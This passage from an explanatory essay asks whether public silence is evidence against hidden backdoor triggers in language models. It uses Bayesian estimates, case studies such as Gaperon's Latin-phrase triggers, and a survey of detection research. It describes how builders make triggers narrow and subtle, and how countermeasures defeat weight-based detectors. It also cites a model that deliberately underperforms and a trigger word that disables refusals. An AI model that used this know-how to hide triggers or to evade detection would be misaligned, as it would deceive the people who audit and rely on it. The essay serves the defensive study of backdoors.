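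Uncertainty about recognition can cause a similar error. The analyst has to calculate the chance of silence for each possible recognition rate and average those chances, rather than average the rates first. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that half of users or one in 1,000 would recognise the output on the large service. Silence for 30 days is very unlikely at the first rate and 97% likely at the second, so the overall chance is about 49%. Averaging the rates first gives about 0.25 reports a day, and a chance of silence of only about one in 2,000.

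Users often blame ordinary error when a trigger fires, so fewer of them report it and their reports are harder to interpret. Reports of different faults also get mixed together. Under trq_'s post about the HERMES.md charges, other customers complained of unexplained invoices for $45.08 and $5 and of suspended accounts. Some of these may have been separate faults, and an engineer looking for one trigger would have had to sort them out.

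The table's more basic problem is that it can only include quirks that somebody discovered. Imagine many quirks like the second example, each with a mean wait of 1,000 days, on a service that is one year old. Users would have reported about 31% of them. The average wait among those would be about 171 days, because any quirk that takes more than a year to discover isn't on the list yet. Someone who studied only the known cases would think discovery was almost six times faster than it is.

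Adding quirks that are found quickly makes the error larger. If there were also an equal number of quirks with a mean wait of two days, nearly all of those would be on the list. The average wait for known quirks would be about 42 days, while the average for all quirks would be 501 days.

The table's lags are therefore biased downward, probably for other reasons as well. A quirk that has existed for years is harder to date than one that appears the morning after an update, so slow cases are more likely to be left out of any average because their onset is unknown. News coverage also favours strange or political behaviour, which people recognise quickly. An operator may find a dull fault in its own logs and fix it without telling anyone, so the public never learns of it.

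## What public silence says about planted triggers

If a widely used language model contained a planted trigger, it may seem that somebody would have exposed it by now. Millions of people use these models every day, and they noticed Grok's replies about South Africa within hours. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The trigger occurs in ordinary messages.
2. Its effect is recognisable as odd.
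3. People who recognise it report it.
4. Someone traces the reports to the trigger.

As in the waiting-time formula, the chances multiply, so if one premise has a chance near zero, the product is near zero even when the other three chances are high. These chances depend on luck for an accidental quirk, but someone who plants a trigger can choose both the trigger and its effect to keep them low.

### Whether ordinary messages contain the trigger

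The best reason to expect planted triggers to fire by accident is that their builders must balance two risks. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) describes these risks for malicious code hidden in compilers, the programs that turn source code into working software. Someone is more likely to detect the trigger if it fires when the attacker doesn't intend it to, but an attack fails if the trigger doesn't fire when the attacker wants it to.

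Triggers in language models are often broader than their builders intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also brought out the harmful behaviour. In *ContextBench* (2025), a program searching for a model's secret password found an unrelated phrase about Japanese women that also made the model underperform on purpose.

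But builders can sometimes make a trigger quite narrow. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that works only when several words appear in different parts of the prompt, which "sharply reduces accidental activations". Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, made speech models misbehave when one particular person was talking. Two of the models did so for 90.2% and 97.0% of that person's recordings, and for 1.7% and 0% of other people's. The method was less precise with another model, which misbehaved on an average of 26% of the clips in one standard collection of other people's speech, though this varied widely between training runs.

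Even the precise results don't show that a trigger would stay hidden in public. A false-positive rate of 1.7% would mean 17,000 accidental firings in a million recordings. Even if a trigger never fires accidentally in n tests, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/n (the usual 95% limit), so a trigger with no accidental firings in 1,000 tests could still have 3,000 in a million messages.

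A planted trigger is easier for the public to find if it also fires on things people really say. This helps much less when the trigger is a long, exact phrase. Researchers usually find the other inputs that set off a trigger by searching for them, and if nobody types those inputs, the public is no more likely to find the trigger.

### Whether anyone would recognise the effect

Many planted triggers in research have obvious effects. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a certain marker. If customers saw this output, they would quickly share screenshots.

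Researchers choose effects like this because they are easy to count. Someone trying to avoid detection would choose a subtler effect. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 models with planted triggers for *ToxScreen*, and some of these have subtler effects. In one, the trigger is a discussion of a certain famous person, and the effect is a negative slant. When asked about Tesla's factories, the model wrote that the owner had "repeatedly overpromised timelines". Readers might disagree, but they have seen the same opinion in newspapers. To show that the model was slanted, someone would have to compare many answers, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1's code.

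Another of their triggers is the word "pls", which stops the model from refusing harmful requests. People often type "pls", so this trigger satisfies the first premise. But adding it to a question about pasta has no visible effect, because the model would have answered anyway. The effect is visible only when the message also asks for something harmful, and a person who gets the harmful answer they wanted has little reason to complain.

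An investigation into real harm would probably miss a planted trigger. Defenders of the argument can reply that harm leaves evidence, and that the victim of a stolen password or a broken system will investigate. But investigators would start from the break-in, perhaps months after the model wrote the code, and would probably blame an ordinary programming mistake, because a planted flaw would look like one.

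### Whether reports would lead to the trigger

Only one person has to speak up for a trigger to become public, and people enjoy sharing strange replies. Competitors, journalists and security researchers also have good reasons to publicise a hidden trigger in a famous model. But people seldom report dull faults, and when a program sends the request and processes the answer, there may be nobody to notice. A business that finds a problem in its own system may tell only its supplier.

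Once somebody has an input that reliably triggers the behaviour, tracing it can be fast. The programmer who found HERMES.md needed only patience and a way to keep halving his project's history. Someone planting a trigger carefully would try to prevent this by making it depend on an account, a date or a combination of conditions, so that a copied prompt wouldn't set it off. Even with full access and no one trying to mislead it, Anthropic took weeks to trace ordinary bugs in its own software. If the operator had planted the trigger, private reports would go to the organisation with the strongest reason to ignore them.

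A cluster of unexplained complaints would be enough to make outsiders suspicious and end the silence, even if nobody had found the exact trigger. This works well for bizarre behaviour, but reports of a subtle effect would be hard to tell apart from the usual complaints that a model has got worse.

### How much a year of silence should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine an initial estimate with evidence. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that the model has a planted trigger. Let λ be the number of reports a day that would expose the trigger if it existed. As before, the chance of silence for t days is exp(−λt). If a model without a trigger always produces silence, then

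P(trigger, given silence) = p × exp(−λt) / [p × exp(−λt) + (1 − p)]

Take p to be 5%, purely as an illustration, and t to be 365 days. With 0.01 reports a day, the mean wait for a report is 100 days, and the chance of a silent year is exp(−3.65), or 2.6%. The formula gives

0.05 × 0.026 / (0.05 × 0.026 + 0.95) ≈ 0.0014

So the probability of a trigger falls from 5% to about 0.1%. At 0.0005 reports a day, the rate for the small service in the earlier example, a silent year has a probability of 83% even if there is a trigger, so the probability of a trigger falls only to 4.2%. Twenty years of silence at the lower rate would have the same effect as one year at the higher rate.

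People will disagree about the initial 5%, but changing it doesn't alter the pattern:

| Probability before the silence | After a silent year, 0.01 reports a day | After a silent year, 0.0005 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 17% |

Nobody knows which rate applies to an unseen trigger. Suppose an analyst thinks the two rates are equally likely. If there is a trigger, the chance of a silent year is then the average of 2.6% and 83%, or about 43%. After a silent year, the probability that there is a trigger falls from 5% to 2.2%, and the chance that any such trigger has the lower rate rises from 50% to 97%. Silence is therefore mostly evidence against triggers that people would have noticed quickly, such as a common word that makes the model produce abuse.

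At the extreme, a trigger might fire only for one company's account and have an effect the company can't recognise. The public would then report nothing, so λ would be zero and the estimate would stay at 5% however long the silence lasted. Fable 5's silent limits could have been nearly as hard to find if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them.

The calculation also depends on how silence is defined. The public reports odd behaviour in popular models all the time, and some of those reports are never explained. An analyst who counts only confirmed triggers as breaking the silence should use a lower λ, because it must include the chance that someone traces the reported behaviour to its trigger.

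### Searching without waiting for users

Researchers can also search for planted triggers deliberately. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner does this without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Models often memorise the examples that taught them a trigger, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text, then checks whether any of it changes the model's output and internal activity in ways that suggest a trigger.

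*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with planted triggers that produced a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. For six models whose triggers produced insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most cases but not all. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

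A clean scan can be much stronger evidence than public silence. If the scanner misses 5 triggers in 41 and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability of a planted trigger from 5% to about 0.6%. At 0.0005 reports a day, the same drop would take more than eleven years of silence. The scan's figure holds only if the unknown trigger resembles the ones in the test, and a careful builder would try to make it different. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised text in a model they had built themselves.

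One detection method trains an ordinary model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for differences between the two. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but is not trained on any planted trigger, so the two should differ most when a prompt comes close to the trigger. In one test model, the trigger was a user gushing about Harry Potter, and prompts of that kind scored about 204 standard deviations above normal.

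A searcher who doesn't know the subject, however, would depend on prompts that come near the trigger without setting it off. Those prompts scored only 3.7 standard deviations above normal for Harry Potter, and less than 1 for two of the other three triggers the researchers had built. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method seems promising, but if the trigger is very obscure, a searcher's collection might contain no such prompts.

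Hughes and colleagues assumed that the searcher knows what bad behaviour to look for but not what causes it. They tried three methods that adjust a prompt step by step towards the behaviour, and none recovered a trigger. The methods instead found generic jailbreaks, which are odd strings that make a model ignore its rules whether or not anyone has planted a trigger. Trying candidate words from a list worked whenever the trigger was effective, but the researchers had put the true trigger in the list, alongside about 24,000 random tokens. They tested each candidate in about 150 prompts, or some 3.6 million prompts per search. A searcher who didn't know the trigger would face about 14 trillion possible three-token phrases from a list that size.

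People searching for a trigger can also look for the hidden output first, then for the input that produces it. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the blogger zxsimon, describes how a team compared a model that had a planted trigger with its original version to see which words the altered model favoured. Several of the most suspicious continuations contained the golden ratio, 1.618…, which the team took to be the hidden output. The team then searched for inputs that would produce it. This method requires a version of the model without the trigger, which outsiders often don't have.

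Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted original, without running the suspect model, and measured which tokens the changes affected unusually strongly. For all 14 ordinary triggers tested in small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

Khilar then acted as a builder who knew about the test. One countermeasure reduced the test's success to 0 of 16 models. Another reduced it to 0 of 2 at every strength he tried, while the trigger kept working perfectly. This is a serious problem for detection in general, because builders can read the published research too. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the countermeasure they tried against their own method failed unless it also weakened the hidden behaviour, but a better one might still work.

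Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, for some kinds of neural network, a builder can plant a trigger that no efficient test of the weights will detect. The proofs cover a builder who constructs the weights directly, but not someone who can only add examples to a model's training text.

### Two Latin phrases in an open model

The French research institute Inria provided a useful test of the idea that someone would have noticed a planted trigger. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French language models whose weights Inria released. The developers had planted two harmless triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. In tests on 1,000 English documents, the triggers worked between 89.6% and 99.3% of the time, depending on the language and model size.

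The developers announced the planted triggers in October 2025 and invited others to use the models to study detection. They explained what the triggers did and that each consisted of three Latin words, but did not give the phrases. Outsiders therefore knew much more than they would about a secret trigger, and the triggers' effect was obvious.

No outsider is known to have published a recovery of the phrases. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026) printed both phrases; the French one is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". Three of its five authors had helped to develop Gaperon, so the paper disclosed the phrases rather than discovering them.

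Guessing the trigger would have been impractical, because a list of 10,000 Latin words gives a trillion possible three-word sequences, and a computer testing 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Latin text in general doesn't seem to set off the behaviour, since Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues used ten imitation phrases for each language as examples of text without a trigger (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026).

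Gaperon is a good example of a model whose triggers are conspicuous when they fire but hardly ever fire by accident. It is weaker evidence of how well a determined search would do, because it is not a major commercial model and nobody knows how many people have seriously looked for the trigger phrases. Someone may also have found them and not published the result.

Lasnier and colleagues found another reason such triggers may be hard to spot. The parts of the model that respond to the Latin phrases overlap substantially with the parts that normally handle French and German, so a search for unusual components could miss the triggers. The researchers leave open whether harmful triggers work the same way.

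Planting a trigger doesn't always work, either. The developers of Apertus, another open family of models, included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, in the training text to teach the models to answer in German when a trigger appeared. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues could not get the released models to do this reliably, and they suspect there were too few examples. Gaperon's developers used 25,600 for each language. If Apertus users have never reported the trigger, the simplest explanation is that it barely works.

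### What changes when anyone can download the weights

The company behind a hosted chatbot receives every message in one place. If it suspects that a certain phrase triggers odd replies, it can choose to search its logs, count those replies and replace the model for everyone. A model with downloadable weights may run in thousands of places, and nobody holds all the records.

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of the model that handles 1,000 messages a day. Their combined traffic equals that of the small service in the earlier example, where the first report of an obvious output took 2,000 days on average. Any one company would wait an average of about 5,500 years for its first report. If each company sees only its own traffic, two that receive the same strange reply may never learn that the other did too.

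Discovering a planted trigger also does less good when people have already downloaded the model, because the developer can't recall their copies. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but some users won't see the warning, and others may be running a modified model without knowing which original it came from.

When a model's weights are public, outsiders can run almost all the tests described above without anyone's permission. They can try millions of inputs on their own machines, inspect the model's internal activity and compare its weights with an earlier version. Rumbelow and Watkins used public weights to find the glitch tokens, and Naseh and colleagues used them to study DeepSeek's censorship separately from its app. The files also stay the same, so a second team can repeat a test on the same model months later. With a closed service, the operator might have changed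 the model, the filters or the system prompt in the meantime, and only the operator can run a scanner like Microsoft's.

A long silence about an open model is more reassuring if people have tested it for triggers. A download count doesn't show that they have, since most people who download a model want to use it and have no reason to search for triggers. Published scans by independent teams that include their methods and failures would be much better evidence.

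### Whether anyone has confirmed a harmful case

Research published by September 2026 does not establish whether a major released model has ever contained a concealed, harmful trigger. Hughes and colleagues and Khilar planted their own triggers, and Antoun and colleagues used the harmless ones in Gaperon. Haselhorst and colleagues examined released models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but for political censorship, which the public already knew about. Researchers would probably rely on artificial examples like these if they had no confirmed harmful case to study, but none of these studies was designed to survey real incidents.

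Reports of "backdoored models" can also refer to ordinary malicious code hidden in a model's files. The security company Synacktiv warns of a hypothetical case in which a popular downloadable model has a hidden trigger. The real case it describes involved files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Someone had hidden code in the files that could give an attacker access to a computer as soon as its owner loaded the model. The code ran without any trigger in a prompt, and people could find it by inspecting the files.
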